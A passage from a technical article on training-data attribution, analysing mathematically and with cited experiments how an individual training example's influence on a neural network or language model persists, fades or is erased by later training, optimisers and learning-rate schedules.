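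The preserved changes had almost no effect on the network's predictions for ordinary test digits, though they did affect its output on white noise and on digits with inverted colours. Because the formula ends with the query gradient, an early example's effect can survive in the weights without changing predictions on queries that resemble the later data. Lasting early influence is most likely to appear on queries that later data do not cover, such as questions about an old task in continual learning. However, Belrose and Scherlis trained on a single dataset, so their experiment does not test that case directly.

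Curvature usually erases influence, but extremely steep directions are an exception. When $\eta\lambda$ is above 1, each step overshoots and reverses the sign of the gap, and at $\eta\lambda=2$ the gap doesn't shrink at all. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) reports a small image classifier that ended training with its largest curvature close to $2/\eta$ over a range of learning rates. At higher learning rates, the outcome became chaotic. At $\eta\lambda=1.99$, 13% of a gap would survive 200 steps, so the steepest direction may keep an early effect much longer than moderately steep ones do.

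The decay factors also explain where the inverse Hessian in the influence function comes from. Suppose an example is equally likely to occur at any of $K$ steps. Its average effect in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ is then proportional to

$$\eta\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(1-\eta\lambda)^j=\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^K}{\lambda}$$

which approaches $1/\lambda$ in a long run. Wang and colleagues derive the influence function this way, on the assumption that the weights, the Hessian and the learning rate hardly change during training. With $\eta\lambda=0.05$, 200 steps are enough to reach the limit. With $\eta\lambda=0.0005$ they get less than a tenth of the way, so the influence function overstates the average effect in that direction more than tenfold.

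### How later examples shrink an earlier one's influence

Wang and colleagues rewrite the decay as a series of interactions between examples. Let $v_s(z)$ be the part of the occurrence's gradient that is left in the weights at the end of training:

$$v_s(z)=\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,g_z,\qquad g_z=\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_s)$$

They call this vector the data value embedding. Its dot product with a query gradient is the estimated effect on that query. They then replace each Hessian with an average of gradient outer products, $H_k\approx\frac1B\sum_i g_{ki}g_{ki}^{\top}$, where $g_{ki}$ is the gradient of the $i$-th example in batch $k$. To justify this, they assume that the model's probability for the right answer is roughly linear in the weights. Multiplying out the product gives their Theorem 2, adapted here to average over the batch:

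$$v_s(z)=\frac{\eta_s}{B}\Big[g_z-\sum_{k=s+1}^{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(g_{ki}^{\top}g_z)\,v_k(z_{ki})\Big]$$

An occurrence's influence thus starts as its full gradient and shrinks with every later example whose gradient overlaps with that gradient. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an early document about "quantum computing". If many similar documents follow, the model could learn the same things from them, so the early one keeps less of its influence than if it had remained one of the few on its subject.

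Under the theorem, a later example that contradicts an early one reduces its influence as much as a later example that repeats it. Reversing the sign of a later gradient reverses both the dot product $g_{ki}^{\top}g_z$ and the vector $v_k(z_{ki})$, so the amount subtracted stays the same. For instance, with an early gradient of (1, 0), a learning rate of 0.1 and one later example, a later gradient of either (1, 0) or (−1, 0) leaves 0.9 of the early gradient, while (0, 1) leaves all of it. The contradicting example pushes the model the other way in both runs, so it does not widen the gap between them.

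The persistence of an early example's influence depends on whether later examples are about the same thing, not on which side they take. Consistent with this, Belrose and Scherlis found that training preserved much the same directions even when they shuffled the labels of the training images.

Opposing gradients are rarely the same size, though, and the outer-product approximation exaggerates the difference. Suppose a model's single weight is the log odds of a claim, and the model gives the claim a probability of 0.9. A text that affirms the claim has a gradient of −0.1, and one that denies it has a gradient of 0.9. Squaring these gives curvatures of 0.01 and 0.81, but the exact curvature is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in both cases. Theorem 2 would therefore underestimate how much the affirmation erases by a factor of nine, and overestimate how much the denial erases by the same factor. These errors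 cancel on average if nine texts in ten affirm the claim, matching the model's probability, but not if the data change and denials become common while that probability is still high.

Outer products also have no negative curvature, so the approximation rules out the kind of growth in the last row of the table, even if the true Hessian would produce it.

### Learning rate, weight decay, momentum and Adam

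A high learning rate at step $s$ enlarges the effect of an example used at that step, while high learning rates afterwards make that effect fade faster in steep directions. In the direction with $\eta\lambda=0.05$, halving the learning rate for the 200 later steps raises the surviving fraction from 0.000035 to about 0.006. Lowering it steadily from its full value to zero over those steps has about the same result. A schedule that ends with very small learning rates therefore helps preserve the influence of examples used just before the decline, but examples used during the decline make smaller changes.

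Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each step. With a decay coefficient $w$, it multiplies the gap by a further $1-\eta w$ in every direction, including the flat ones, so in a long run even influence that no later example affects slowly disappears. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a coefficient of 0.1, the factor is 0.99997, which removes less than 1% of the gap over 200 steps but leaves only about 5% of it after 100,000 steps.

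Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average, $m_{k+1}=\beta m_k+(1-\beta)g_k$, so part of an example's gradient takes effect in later steps. With $\beta=0.9$, a tenth of it takes effect immediately and 65% within ten steps. In nearly flat directions, the long-run decay is close to that of plain gradient descent. In steep directions, momentum limits how fast later updates can erase the gap the example left in the weights. Each step multiplies areas in the plane of the weight gap and the momentum gap by $\beta$, so the gap's long-run decay factor can't be below $\sqrt{\beta}$, or about 0.949, per step. Over 20 steps that factor compounds to 0.35, whereas plain gradient descent with $\eta\lambda=0.5$ would leave about a millionth of the gap.

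Most language models train with Adam or a variant of it, which keeps a running average of the gradients and another, $v$, of their squares, and divides the step for each weight by the square root of $v$. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, work out how a small difference passes through AdamW, the version with separate weight decay. Leaving out some small corrections, a difference $\delta^\theta$ in the weights and differences $\delta^m$ and $\delta^v$ in the two averages evolve as

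$$\delta^m_{k+1}=\beta_1\delta^m_k+(1-\beta_1)H_k\delta^\theta_k$$

$$\delta^v_{k+1}=\beta_2\delta^v_k+2(1-\beta_2)\,g_k\odot H_k\delta^\theta_k$$

$$\delta^\theta_{k+1}=(1-\eta_kw)\,\delta^\theta_k-\eta_k\left[\frac{\delta^m_{k+1}}{\sqrt{v_{k+1}}}-\frac{m_{k+1}\odot\delta^v_{k+1}}{2\,v_{k+1}^{3/2}}\right]$$

where $g_k$ is the batch gradient and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. An occurrence therefore affects later training in three ways: it moves the weights, it stays for a while in the average gradient, and through $v$ it changes how large a step each weight takes in response to other examples.

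Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ also changes which directions count as steep. If a weight usually has small gradients, Adam enlarges its steps, so later updates can erase a difference there much sooner than plain gradient descent would at the same learning rate. Wang and colleagues derived their formula for plain gradient descent and acknowledge that it does not extend directly to Adam, but they use it as a proxy and say that it worked in their experiments. Liu and colleagues' results suggest caution about leaving out Adam's memory of past gradients. At ten checkpoints, they altered the weights, the average gradient or the average squared gradient by a tiny amount, then continued training on identical batches. After 200 steps, altering either average had changed the updates about as much as altering the weights. The average difference from the unaltered run's updates was 0.505 times the size of the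 update for the weights, 0.507 for the average gradient and 0.529 for the average squared gradient.

### Where the first-order formula fails

Like the influence function, the formula estimates the effect of removing an example by extrapolating linearly from a slight reduction in its share. Removing thousands of documents is a much larger change than removing one example from a large batch, and the documents' separate effects may not add up to their combined effect. In the stream of targets 1, 0, 1, the formula gives the exact effect of removing either copy of the target-1 example, but the sum of the two estimates falls short of the effect of removing both. Wang and colleagues accept that summing their scores over a whole dataset may reduce accuracy.

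A non-convex loss can cause a much larger error, because the two runs may pass through regions with different curvature. For example, the single-weight loss $\theta^4/4-\theta^2/2$ has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. Suppose an early occurrence left the weight at 0.001, and without it the weight would have been −0.001. After 1,000 further steps with a learning rate of 0.01, the first run is near 1 and the second is near −1, so the occurrence made a difference of about 2, but the formula predicts about 0.004. The formula uses curvature only from the actual run, where it turns positive as the weight approaches 1, so the predicted gap shrinks again after its early growth.

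Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the error for non-convex losses. They assume that no gradient is larger than $G$ and that the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $\Lambda_H$ as the weights move. The learning rate at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps must be $C/\sqrt{Tt}$, and the curvature must be at most $\Lambda/\sqrt t$. Then the estimated gap $\hat\delta_T$ satisfies

$$\|\delta_T-\hat\delta_T\|\le\tfrac{32}{3}\,G^2C^3\Lambda_H\,e^{C\Lambda}$$

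The error bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the error can't grow indefinitely in a long run. But the effect being measured shrinks as $T$ grows, since under this schedule the skipped gradient separates the two runs by at most $CG/\sqrt{Ts}$. Quadrupling the length of training halves this maximum separation. In a long run, the error bound therefore allows an error many times larger than the effect. The bound is probably too pessimistic, because the proof allows the runs to be as far apart as if they had moved in opposite directions since the start, when in fact they begin one gradient apart.

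The theorem's conditions are a more serious problem. Under them, the combined effect of learning rate and curvature over the whole run, which determines how much a gap can shrink or grow, is at most about $C\Lambda\ln T/\sqrt T$. This is $0.09\,C\Lambda$ for 10,000 steps and tends to zero as training gets longer. The theorem therefore applies to long runs in which later updates hardly change the gap, and is little help with strong decay or amplification. Curvature also may not fall as the theorem requires. In the small classifier from *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, it ended near $2/\eta$, which rises when the learning rate $\eta$ falls.

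### How sensitive are real training runs?

Several groups have copied a network partway through training, changed the copy's weights very slightly, and continued training both on the same batches. This resembles removing one occurrence of an example from training, except that most of the changes were in random directions.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks, mainly image classifiers, and slightly changed the weights of one network in each pair. They also tried changes in the direction of a batch's gradient, which imitate one extra training step. They then measured the loss barrier, the rise in loss along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. A high barrier means the networks ended up in different valleys of the loss. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a high barrier. The same small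 changes 0.5% of the way through training produced much lower barriers, and halfway through, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights produced any barrier. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop in sensitivity using a change of size $10^{-7}$. In one of their networks, the drop came at about step 2,500.

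Kwok and colleagues found that larger batches and a longer warm-up (the period in which the learning rate rises from near zero) made training more stable. Weight decay made it less stable, even though its direct effect is to shrink any gap between the copies. They suspect that it leads training into regions where the loss curves more sharply. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, which it would have done if each step had multiplied it by the same factor.

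Language models can be most sensitive to small changes partway through training rather than at the start. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps and found the greatest sensitivity at step 2,000. A change of size $10^{-5}$ at that step altered 35.7% of the model's top choices for the next token 200 steps later. About 27% differed 1,000 steps later, compared with at most 1.5% when the change came at step 4,000. With other seeds, the most sensitive checkpoint was at step 1,500 or 3,500. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was much less sensitive, with about 2.3% disagreement.

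The average loss barely changed in any of these comparisons. In the smaller model, the change at step 2,000 altered 28 of 200 answers to questions about everyday physics, but accuracy stayed at exactly 56%. An occurrence could therefore have a small, predictable effect on the average loss and a large, unpredictable effect on a particular answer. A user who asks about Warsaw wants to trace the effect on that particular answer.

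Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, raise the most serious problem for any first-order estimate. They trained about 500,000 networks to measure how the chance of a different outcome depends on the size $\varepsilon$ of a change in the initial weights, and fitted that chance to $\varepsilon^{\phi}$. If $\phi$ were 1, halving the change would halve the chance. In a toy network, $\phi$ was 0.08, so halving the chance takes a change almost 6,000 times smaller. For an image classifier, $\phi$ was 0.000 ± 0.002 across ten orders of magnitude. First-order estimates use derivatives, which are accurate only for small enough changes, and no size they could test on the classifier was small enough. Their main measure counts outcomes as different when different neurons become inactive, which need not affect what the network does, but they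 also report near-zero exponents for the networks' behaviour. However, they changed only the initial weights, and Kwok and colleagues found that training is most sensitive to changes at initialization.

Linear estimates are more accurate in other cases. Belrose and Scherlis found that in a typical preserved direction, the final weights responded as the linear calculation predicted even to changes a million times larger than the smallest they tried. In the direction that training amplified most, the prediction failed once the change reached a size between 0.1 and 1. In the arithmetic experiments of Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, influence scores predicted the results of retraining well over windows of 100 steps, which give a gap little time to grow. Before applying the formula over a longer stretch, one can test it there by rerunning training twice from a checkpoint, with a tiny change to the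 weights the first time and double that change the second, and checking whether the effect also doubles.

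## Which examples matter most when each is seen only once?

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) explains that developers usually train large language models in a single pass because repeating old data is inefficient while new data are abundant. Each example then contributes to one gradient step, and training moves on before the model has fitted it. A model trained for several passes sees every example again in the last pass. In a single pass, the model may see the first example hundreds of thousands of steps before training ends, with no later repetition to restore what subsequent updates erase.

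How much an example matters in the end depends on the learning rate when it occurred, the size of its gradient at that point, and the fraction of its effect that survives later training. The learning-rate schedule alone can favour almost any position. In the single-weight example with a constant rate of 0.5, the last example supplies half of the final weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Now let the learning rate at step $k$ be $1/k$. The weight is then the running average of the targets so far, and each of the $T$ examples contributes exactly the same amount:

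$$\frac1s\prod_{k=s+1}^{T}\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)=\frac1s\cdot\frac sT=\frac1T$$

An early example has a larger effect at first and then loses more of it, and under this schedule the two cancel.

### Three phases of influence

Wang and colleagues estimated how a batch's influence depends on when in training the model sees it. They trained Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model, on 1% of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and computed how much each batch affected the final model's loss on held-out text from the same collection. Batches from a very brief period at the start had exceptionally high influence. Influence then stayed low for a long stretch before rising gradually until the end of training.

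They explain the high start by the size of the gradients, which are large while the loss is falling fast and then shrink rapidly. Their method approximates curvature by squared gradients, so the small gradients of later batches can't erase much of a large early gradient's influence. The earliest batches still lose a lot of influence as training goes on, but they start with so much that they stay ahead. From about iteration 2,000, gradients shrink much more slowly, so batches start with similar influence and those followed by more training lose more of it. This explains both the low middle and the later rise.

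The explanation for the start of training depends partly on the approximation. True curvature need not shrink along with the gradients, and if it stays high, later training erases more of the early effect than the formula predicts. Wang and colleagues checked their scores against actual removals only in small image classifiers. For Pythia, which they trained with AdamW, they relied on the plain-gradient-descent proxy described earlier. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for AdamW to correct what they call the dominant configuration-level error in such methods. The remaining error depends on the learning rate and the length of the trajectory, which is a reason to trust the scores of the earliest batches least.

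Wang and colleagues divide each batch's score by the learning rate at its step. This removes the schedule's direct effect on how far a batch moves the weights, though the rates of later steps still influence the decay. The learning rate in their run rose for 2,000 iterations and then fell along a cosine curve. If the rise was linear, the rate at iteration 200 was a tenth of its peak, so a batch there had a tenth of the effect of a batch with the same score at the peak. The three phases therefore describe influence per unit of learning rate, and the batches that changed the final model most may not be the ones with the highest scores.

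The same phases appeared when the researchers trained GPT-2 from scratch. But when they continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile, there was no rise at the end. A rise did appear when they continued training on Wikitext-103, a much smaller set of Wikipedia articles, and they attribute it to overfitting over three passes. So in continual learning, the latest data don't necessarily have the most influence per unit of learning rate.

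*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* compared training on the same samples from the Pile in random order and in several orders based on features such as word frequency. The models went through the same broad phases of learning each time, and the order mainly changed which data fell into each phase. Because this result concerns learning rather than influence, it doesn't show that the three phases of influence would still occur if the data order changed.

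### Choosing data only some of the time

If influence is low in the middle of training, selecting data carefully then should help little. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method that draws twice as many candidates as a batch needs and keeps the half whose gradients are closest in direction to the gradient of a small validation batch. Doing this throughout training improved the model, but it requires extra computation at every step.

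Selecting examples only in the first 2,000 iterations and after iteration 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement and cut the extra computation by more than a factor of five. Selecting only during the high-influence period at the start, which was less than 4% of training, gave about half of the improvement. The learning rate was still rising during that period, so the benefit did not come from large steps.

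The test supports the claim that timing matters, but it doesn't confirm the scores of individual batches. The model went through the whole dataset under every strategy, so selecting well-matched examples early also meant leaving the others for later. The gain could come partly from a better order.

### When an exact copy is not the most influential example

Researchers measure memorisation using self-influence, which is a training passage's influence on the model's loss on that same passage. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikitext-103 for three epochs and used a training passage about a military video game as the query. After the first epoch, when the model had seen each passage once, a passage about the history of war ranked as more influential than the query passage itself. After the second and third epochs, the query passage ranked first.

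They explain that the passage first occurred in the low-influence middle of that pass, so later training had undone much of its effect. This is one illustrative case based on estimated scores that were not checked by retraining. Still, it suggests that when a model is trained in a single pass, the training text closest to an output may not be its main cause. In the first pass, a related passage seen at a more influential point can matter more than an exact copy.

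### How well the final model retains data from each position

Instead of estimating influence, one can ask how well the final model fits the batches it trained on at different times. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, compute the final model's loss on every training batch $\mathcal B_t$, in the original order:

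$$\mathcal L_{\text{re}}(t)=L(\mathcal B_t,\theta_T)$$

All the batches are random samples from one distribution, so the smoothed curve's shape reflects their position in training, not their content. The researchers studied 600 such curves, from models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The final models did about as well on early batches as on text they had never seen. They retained later batches best, but often not the very last ones, which had little effect because the learning rate was near zero by then.

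Bergsma and colleagues can predict this shape before training. Because of weight decay, AdamW's final weights are a weighted average of all its updates. With $w$ for the weight-decay coefficient, update $i$ has the coefficient

$$c_i=\eta_i w\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j w)$$

The shape depends mainly on the timescale $\tau=1/(\eta wT)$, which is roughly the fraction of the run that the average covers. Runs with different learning rates, weight decays and batch sizes but the same $\tau$ gave very similar curves. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the coefficient peaks when a fraction $\sqrt\tau$ of the run remains. With $\tau=0.1$, the peak comes when 32% of the run remains, and an update at the very start has less than 4% of the peak coefficient.

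These coefficients alone overstate how well the model retains early data, since a batch's gradient becomes out of date as the weights move. The prediction therefore includes a power of the training fraction $\hat t$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\hat{\mathcal L}_{\text{re}}(\hat t)=1-c(\hat t)^{1/2}\,\hat t^{\,m}$$

With $m=1$, the low point in the example moves from 32% before the end to 21% before the end. A rule for $m$ fitted on the smallest models predicted curves that correlated at about 0.98 with the real ones, even for a model with 3.3 billion parameters.

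The curve also proved useful for deciding when to place data in training. The researchers trained ten versions of a 610-million-parameter model, each with 5 billion tokens of a code-rich mixture in a different tenth of the run. The loss on code was lowest when the mixture was at the curve's low point. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, and the best place for the mixture was before the drop. The same reasoning may explain why training on maths problems at the end did not help Llama 3 405B, although it helped the 8B model. According to Bergsma and colleagues, that final phase lasted only about three steps, at a learning rate already close to zero.

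These results match the three phases in the middle of training but not at the start, where the re-evaluation curve shows no sign of high retention. The two measures can differ because an early batch may teach the model things that help with all text. This lowers the loss on every batch alike, so the early batch has a high influence on validation loss without producing a dip in the curve.

*Octen-WebGR* (2026), which trains a model to retrieve web pages by generating their identifiers, reports forgetting even with a weight decay of zero, so weight decay is not the only cause. The amount of forgetting depended on the sum of the learning rates after an exposure, not on the number of steps. The model retained pairs followed by 5,900 steps at low learning rates as well as it retained pairs it saw later. This is what one would expect if later gradients cause the forgetting.

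The most direct evidence comes from comparing models trained with and without certain documents. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last pretraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The learning rate falls linearly to zero over the stage's 23,852 updates. They replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks with documents from matched pairs, flipping a coin to decide which document of each pair to include. They compared the result with the institute's own run, which used the same data everywhere else. Across 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, training on a document once raised its log probability by 0.0221 per token relative to its partner, or about 2% in probability.

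The researchers used saved checkpoints to follow each effect over time. Documents used before update 4,000 had an initial effect of 0.0843, of which 21% remained at the end. Those used after update 20,000 had an initial effect of only 0.0217, but 82% remained. Both final effects are about 0.018, so the cancellation in the running-average example also happens, approximately, in a real model. The model had lost most of what it learned from the early documents, which someone who measured only the final effects could miss. The loss was probably larger than these figures indicate, because the first measurement came an average of 495 updates after a document was used.

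The balance wasn't perfect. A straight line fitted to the first 90% of the run rises by about 0.008 in total, a third of the average effect. The experiment also replaced thousands of documents at once, and subtracting the partner's change removes their shared effects only on average.

In Banaei and colleagues' run, the learning rate fell almost sixfold between updates 2,000 and 20,000. Dividing a constant influence by that learning rate would produce an almost sixfold rise, much like the last phase that Wang and colleagues found. Some of that phase may therefore reflect the units in which they report influence.

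The cancellation depends on the schedule, as Banaei and colleagues stress, and it need not hold over a whole pretraining run. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted test passages in only one part of training. The final model had not memorised passages that appeared only in the first quarter. It memorised more when the passages appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Some passages occurred up to 256 times, so a model can forget even passages repeated many times early in training if it doesn't see them again.

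Changing the learning-rate schedule can even reverse which position in training is best for valuable data. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes over 250 runs that combined general web text with a fixed amount of maths or code. When the learning rate fell throughout, introducing maths early and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on maths than saving it all for the end, but with a constant learning rate, saving it for the end was better. The best combinations kept the learning rate high until well after the maths was introduced, then lowered it near the end.

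How much an example matters also depends on its content. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida et al., 2026) scores each example by how far it moves the weights towards their final values. Difficult texts contributed relatively more in the middle of pretraining, and texts on science and technology overtook literary ones later on. Larger models went through these changes earlier. A high score doesn't show that an example improved any particular ability.

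### Past influence and future usefulness

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the examples with the highest influence scores so far need not be the best ones to train on next. Data that helped form an ability may be redundant once the model has it, and the model may now benefit from examples that had little effect before it learned the prerequisites.

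The mathematics shows why the two can come apart. Write $J$ for the combined effect of all the updates after step $s$. To first order, an example's past influence on a query and the benefit of using it in the next step are

$$\frac{\eta_s}{B}\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top}J\,\nabla L(z,\theta_s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\eta_T}{B}\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_T)$$

An example's past influence depends on its gradient when the model trained on it, while the benefit of showing it again depends on its gradient now. In the single-weight example with a learning rate of 1, the target-1 example moves the weight to 1. If it came last, it completely determines the final weight, but showing it again would change nothing.

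Matlin and colleagues define the future value of a change in the data relative to the current checkpoint, the data mixture and the remaining training budget. The budget matters because an example that helps now may have little effect by the end of a long run. The selection test on Pythia fits this distinction between past influence and future value, because Wang and colleagues used past influence to decide when to select examples but current gradients to decide which ones to select.

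Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments. Their argument refutes the rule that past influence always predicts future value, but it doesn't establish how often the two differ. Past influence could plausibly still be informative about types of data, since a developer who retrains from scratch will meet the same stages again. But the arithmetic experiments described earlier found almost no agreement between the rankings of individual text blocks across training runs. Matlin and colleagues likewise propose using attribution to find general properties of useful data, then testing these on new data against selection methods that need less compute, with the compute used for attribution included.

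Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced toxic output in a small Pythia model to its training documents. Leaving out the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Leaving out half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The influence scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless documents. When the researchers separated these and penalised only the toxic clusters during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. It remains unknown whether the same way of separating them would work on a different corpus, or better than a classifier that needs little compute.

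## Does an example stop mattering once the model has forgotten it or changed its belief?

An example may still matter after the model has forgotten it or changed its belief. When researchers say that later training has overwritten an example, they may mean any of three things. The behaviour may be gone, meaning the model no longer gives the answer the example taught it. The removal effect may be gone, meaning training without the example would have produced the same model. Or the trace may be gone, meaning nobody could tell from the final model whether the example was in the training data.

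If the removal effect is exactly zero, the trace is gone too, because the models with and without the example are identical. But the lack of a detectable trace doesn't mean the removal effect is zero, since a real effect can be too small to detect. We can infer little about either the removal effect or the trace from the loss of a behaviour.

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each training step moves the weight a tenth of the way to a target. The first step is towards 1 and takes the weight to 0.1. The next twenty steps are either all towards 1 or all towards 0.

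| Later targets | Final weight | Final weight without the early step | Effect of the early step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.012 |
| All 0 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 |

The early step adds 0.012 to the final weight whether the later targets are all 1 or all 0, because each later step multiplies the early step's contribution by 0.9 in both cases. When the later targets are all 1, the model keeps the behaviour the early step taught it, and that step accounts for just over 1% of the final weight. When they are all 0, the model unlearns nearly all of the behaviour, and the early step accounts for all of the remaining weight.

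### Reversing a belief

The curvature in this example is constant, but for a belief it depends on the model's confidence. Let the weight $\theta$ be the log odds of a claim, so that the model gives the claim the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. As in the earlier log-odds example, the curvature is $p(1-p)$ whether a text affirms the claim or denies it, so each update multiplies an earlier example's effect on the log odds by $1-\eta\,p(1-p)$. An update therefore erases the largest share of the effect when the model is undecided. With a learning rate of $\eta=0.1$, it erases 2.5% at $p=0.5$, 0.9% at $p=0.9$ and 0.1% at $p=0.99$.

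Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back to Astana in 2022. Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that the capital is called Nur-Sultan. Training on 100 texts that affirm the claim raises the probability to about 0.90, and then training on 130 texts that deny it lowers the probability to about 0.10. After the denials, 11% of each early affirmation's effect on the log odds remains. If the 130 later texts had also affirmed the claim, 45% would have remained.

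As the earlier discussion of decay found, a contradicting example erases as much as a confirming one at any given probability. Over many steps, though, it matters whether the examples affirm or deny, because this determines which probabilities the model passes through. Denials take the model through probabilities near 0.5, while affirmations move it further towards certainty. A mixed stream erases the most. If affirmations and denials alternated so that $p$ stayed near 0.5, less than 4% of an early effect would survive 130 steps.

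For small steps, there is a simple formula for the surviving fraction:

$$\frac{\delta_T}{\delta_0}\approx\frac{p_T}{p_0}\ \text{under denials},\qquad \frac{\delta_T}{\delta_0}\approx\frac{1-p_T}{1-p_0}\ \text{under affirmations}$$

Two runs that differ by one early example follow the same path, one slightly behind the other. The lag stays the same number of steps, but the steps get shorter as the model becomes more confident. Over a long run of denials, $p_T$ and the early example's remaining effect both fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of denials. This is much slower than the exponential decay under constant curvature.

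The 100 affirmations together still matter after the reversal, even though the model now rejects the claim. Without them, the 130 denials would have lowered the probability from 0.5 to about 0.08, instead of leaving it at 0.10. The affirmations' joint effect on the log odds has shrunk to about an eighth of its original size.

All this follows from a model with one weight, and a real network could behave differently. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes an experiment that could help to test it. A language model's pretraining is continued on true and false versions of the same facts, with false versions making up, for example, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the texts. The paper defines a belief as the model's preference between the true and the false continuation. If the one-weight model is right, the effect of the original pretraining texts should fade fastest when the proportions keep that preference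 weak. Testing this would also require models pretrained without some of the original texts.

### Which later updates caused the loss?

A developer who finds that a behaviour has gone may want to know which later data removed it. Ren and colleagues start from the effect of a single update. Let $o$ be an existing behaviour, in the form of a token $y_o$ that should follow a context $s_o$, and let $u$ be a token that the model trains on at step $t$. With $\pi$ for the model's probabilities, the update changes the log probability of the behaviour by

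$$\Delta_t(o,u)\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_o\mid s_o)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_u\mid s_u)$$

A negative value means that learning $u$ makes the behaviour less likely. TracIn uses the same product. Summing it over the later steps shows which updates made the behaviour less likely.

Ren and colleagues then look inside the product. The last layer of a language model, its readout, is a matrix $W$ that turns the network's internal state $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Write $g=e_y-\pi$ for the prediction error, a vector with 1 at the correct token minus the predicted probabilities. Leaving out a small term for input tokens that the two contexts share,

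$$\Delta_t(o,u)\approx\eta\,(g_o^{\top}g_u)(h_o^{\top}h_u)+\eta\,(W^{\top}g_o)^{\top}(W^{\top}g_u)\sum_{\ell}h_{\ell,o}^{\top}h_{\ell,u}$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers below the readout. The part with $g_o^{\top}g_u$ is a direct conflict or agreement over the same tokens. The part with $W$ lets different tokens affect each other, because the readout links them.

Forgetting can happen in two ways. In a collision, a few updates conflict strongly with what the model predicts. In erosion, many updates each conflict slightly, and their effects add up.

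Collisions are easy to spot because the squared length of the prediction error, $E_u=\|g_u\|^2$, is large. Ren and colleagues call this quantity, which lies between 0 and 2, the energy of the update. Suppose a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95 and "Kraków" 0.01 as the capital of Poland. An update on "Warsaw" has an energy below 0.01, and an update on "Kraków" has an energy of about 1.88. Whenever the energy exceeds $1+\delta$, the update pushes down some other token that had a probability above $\delta$. This suggests why models forget less when they train by reinforcement learning on their own outputs than when they imitate other text: they rarely generate tokens to which they assign very low probability.

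If collisions cause much of the forgetting, skipping the high-energy tokens should prevent it. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on 50,000 maths problems and skipped tokens with energies above various thresholds. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the smallest model's score on a test of following instructions from 42.1% to 27.0%, and a threshold of 1.5 raised it only to 28.7%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the same threshold made the score slightly worse. With a threshold of 1.0, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model did no better on maths problems than before fine-tuning, so that threshold also prevented it from learning what it was supposed to learn. Collisions probably explain only a small part of the loss in these runs.

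The evidence for erosion is stronger. After the same fine-tuning, the researchers asked the models multiple-choice questions and told them to return only A, B, C or D. Qwen3-4B, the 4-billion-parameter model, broke this instruction 11.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 63.7% of the time afterwards. More than half of its responses now used the notation for final answers from the maths solutions. But it could still answer the questions almost as accurately as before. When the researchers extracted its chosen letter from each response, its accuracy had fallen only from 69.4% to 68.1%.

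A controlled experiment shows how much such a loss depends on wording. Ren and colleagues taught models to answer multiple-choice questions in a format with the labels "Question" and "Answer", then trained them on maths problems with either the same labels or "Problem" and "Result". For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, compliance with the multiple-choice format fell from nearly 100% to 44.8% when the labels matched, but only to 99.5% when they differed. The loss appeared under the new labels instead. After maths training with "Problem" and "Result", Qwen3-4B still complied almost perfectly under the old labels but only 13.3% of the time under the new ones. Models that had already been instruction-tuned gave less consistent results, perhaps because their earlier training had mixed many formats.

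To attribute erosion to particular updates, we need an estimate that gets the sign right. The full product of gradients closely matches the measured one-step change. The formula with $W$ and $h$ takes less compute, but it gets the sign right only slightly more often than chance at the start of fine-tuning, and about 70% of the time after 100 updates on similar data. It can be computed periodically during training, but its individual entries remain unreliable, especially the small ones that matter for erosion.

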